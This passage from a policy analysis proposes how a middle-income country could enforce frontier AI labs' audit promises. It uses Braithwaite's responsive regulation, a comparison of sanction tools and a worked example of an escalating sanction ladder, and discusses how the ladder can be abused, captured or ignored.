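Each stage suits a different kind of company. Persuasion works on managers who want to obey the law, and penalties work on those who calculate whether breaking it is worthwhile. Neither works on some companies, often because they lack the competence to comply. Braithwaite's example is a nuclear plant whose managers do not understand the engineering. The only remedy may be to replace them or revoke the plant's licence.

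The approach saves money if the threat of the harshest penalty is believable, because most companies will agree to fix the problem at an early stage. It also makes later penalties seem fairer, since the company has already had a chance to put things right. But a weak state often lacks a believable threat, and its officials may be too few or too poorly paid to handle the discretion the approach gives them.

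In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2005), Braithwaite proposes that a state with little regulatory capacity escalate by bringing in more partners. The state first relies on the company to regulate itself. If that fails, it enlists two outside bodies, such as an industry association and a campaigning group, and if they fail, it enlists more. Partners can include foreign agencies. For example, a health ministry could ask the US Food and Drug Administration to audit an unsafe drug trial that a foreign company was running in the ministry's country.

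Braithwaite also recommends rewarding insiders who expose violations. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department gets the first chance to take over the case. If the department takes over and wins, the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. A whistleblower who wins alone can receive 30%. Such cases brought in more than $12 billion between 1986, when Congress revised the law, and 2003. England relied on similar rewards in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when its state was weak, but people abused them so often that they fell out of use.

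A country could adapt this to AI by paying a share of any fine to an employee who proves that a lab lied in an audit report. It would need working courts or a tribunal, and a way to protect an employee who lives abroad.

Braithwaite's paper illustrates its strategy with examples but does not test whether weak states that enlist partners do better than those that do not. The partners also have their own interests, and a foreign agency may help only when its government dislikes the company concerned. Braithwaite would usually start with dialogue even for a serious breach, which is risky if a lab is about to release a dangerous model. However, he allows a regulator to skip stages when it has compelling reasons.

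### The four tools compared

The ratings below are judgements based on how governments have used each tool, mostly outside AI.

| | Public naming | Procurement exclusion | Licence condition | Liability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise needed** | Low for missed dates, high for rating safety | Low if the buyer uses a trusted list | Low for missed dates, high for judging models | Low for the regulator, often high for the court |
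| **Speed** | Weeks | Weeks to months | Days for a block, months or years for a contested fine | Usually years |
| **Likely size** | Uncertain, depends on who reads it | Small for one poor state, large for a group | Large in a big market, small elsewhere | From trivial to billions of dollars |
| **Reversibility** | The rating is easy to change, the reputation less so | Easy for future orders | Easy to lift a block, but some users may not return | Hard once the company has paid |
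| **Risk of abuse** | Moderate | High if the buyer also judges the breach | High if ministers control the licence | Lower where courts are independent |
| **Strength of evidence** | Moderate for pollution, weak for AI | Good that lists attract suppliers, weak on deterrence | Mixed, with few comparison groups | Limited, with one good study of court orders |

Public naming is the natural first step because it is quick and a government can easily correct a mistake. Procurement exclusion and licence conditions can follow once the company has had time to respond. Liability is too slow to schedule, but it can run alongside the other sanctions. Someone harmed by the model could use the missed audit as evidence in court, whatever the regulator decides.

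### A worked example

Suppose a middle-income country has an AI agency with five staff: two lawyers, an investigator, an engineer and a clerk. A frontier lab earns $80 million a year there, including $6 million from the government. In January 2027, the lab signs the country's minimum set of promises. One is to deliver, by 30 June, a report signed by its external auditor. In return, every ministry will accept that report and ask for no other.

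The agency has already published its sanction ladder, and sends the lab a reminder on 1 June. The lab sends nothing.

| Date | Trigger | Sanction | Outside body | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | No report by the deadline | None yet: a private notice gives the lab 14 days to explain | The auditor, asked whether it has finished | Written reply to the agency |
| 16 July | No report and no valid excuse | Public naming | Partner governments, which publish the same notice | Request for correction, answered within five working days |
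| 1 September | Still no report | No new government orders for the lab's models, including through resellers | A development bank, which applies the rule to projects it funds | Procurement tribunal, within 30 days |
| 1 December | Still no report | A fine of 5% of local revenue, and no new contracts with banks | A foreign AI safety institute, asked whether another audit could replace the missing one; the central bank | Court, which can suspend the fine |
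| 1 March 2028 | Still no report, and a judge approves | No new customers and no new models in the country | Cloud companies, which stop new sales | Hearing before the suspension, then a higher court |

Existing customers keep their service throughout. If the lab delivers a complete report, the agency lifts any restrictions within ten working days and announces this as prominently as it announced the breach. The agency would start with public naming if the lab missed a second deadline within two years.

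The clerk can verify every trigger for a sanction, but the lab may have a good excuse, which is why the first notice matters. For example, its auditor might have gone bankrupt, or a customs office might have lost the sealed copy. The agency can grant one extension of up to 60 days and must publish its reasons. Escalating sanctions that made no allowance for such excuses could fail in court, as India's charge for dropped calls did.

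Suppose instead that the lab sends a thin report on 20 August. The clerk can see whether it lists the models examined and carries the auditor's signature. The engineer may suspect that the auditor had too little access, but cannot prove it. The agency therefore sends the report to the foreign institute under an agreement they signed before the ladder began. The institute has 30 days to say whether the audit reached the promised level of access, and the ladder pauses while it decides. If the institute does not answer, the agency accepts the report and may ask for backchecks like those in Gujarat.

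Assume that new government orders would have been worth $2 million a year and new bank contracts $10 million a year. By March the lab has lost six months of government orders and three months of bank contracts, or $3.5 million in revenue, of which perhaps half would have been profit. With the $4 million fine, the delay has cost it $5.75 million. If completing and sharing the audit would have cost $3 million, the lab would have saved $2.75 million by complying.

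If its contracts allow this, the government can collect the fine by deducting it from the $6 million a year it already pays the lab, which would take eight months. Because the fine is a share of local revenue, the government is less likely to have to bargain it down, as Nigeria did with MTN's fine.

### Where the ladder breaks

A minister might want to use the ladder of sanctions against a lab whose chatbot criticised the government, or one that refused to remove a safety limit. Fixed dates make this harder, because the agency cannot start the process until a lab misses one. The same dates should apply to every signatory, and the ministries that buy AI should have no say in whether a lab has complied. A minister could still forgive friendly labs, so the agency should publish every extension it grants.

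If the government also controls the courts, it may be able to ignore these rules. The outside bodies offer some protection, since a development bank or foreign institute can refuse to take part. The government could still block the lab by itself, but it would find it harder to present this as neutral enforcement of a promise.

The opposite danger is that the lab captures the agency. The lab might offer to build a data centre if the agency stops asking for the report, or hire two of the agency's five staff. Officials could then keep finding reasons to wait, as León's officials did when they extended a failed agreement. Limiting the agency to one extension helps. So would letting a consumer group or rival company ask a court to order the next step if the agency does not take it. Braithwaite recommends involving independent groups in enforcement for this reason. A group that takes money from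 AI companies should have to declare it.

The lab could also ignore the early steps because it doubts that the later ones will happen. If it thinks the government has only an even chance of imposing the $5.75 million in costs, its expected cost is $2.875 million, slightly less than the cost of complying. The government therefore has to carry out the exclusion on 1 September as scheduled.

Some labs would break a promise even if they believed the country would impose every sanction on the ladder. If breaking it let a lab release a model four weeks early and gain $460 million, sanctions that cost it $5.75 million would not change its mind. The lab might leave the country or ask Washington to threaten tariffs. The ladder can secure a copy of an audit, but it cannot by itself make a frontier lab delay an important release.

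At that point the country needs a stronger partner. The country could share its evidence with other governments, which might follow the same ladder on the same dates. If the lab also appeared to have broken EU law, someone could complain through the AI Office's new tool, which is open to any person or organisation, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The complaint could lead to much heavier penalties than the country could impose.

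Eight months is also too long to wait if a model is dangerous now. The agency could have a separate emergency rule that lets it suspend a new model for 14 days when the foreign institute reports a severe and immediate risk. A judge would have to review the suspension within three days, and the suspension would end automatically unless the institute confirmed its finding. A missed audit deadline alone would never justify a suspension under this rule, because a late report is not evidence that a model is dangerous.
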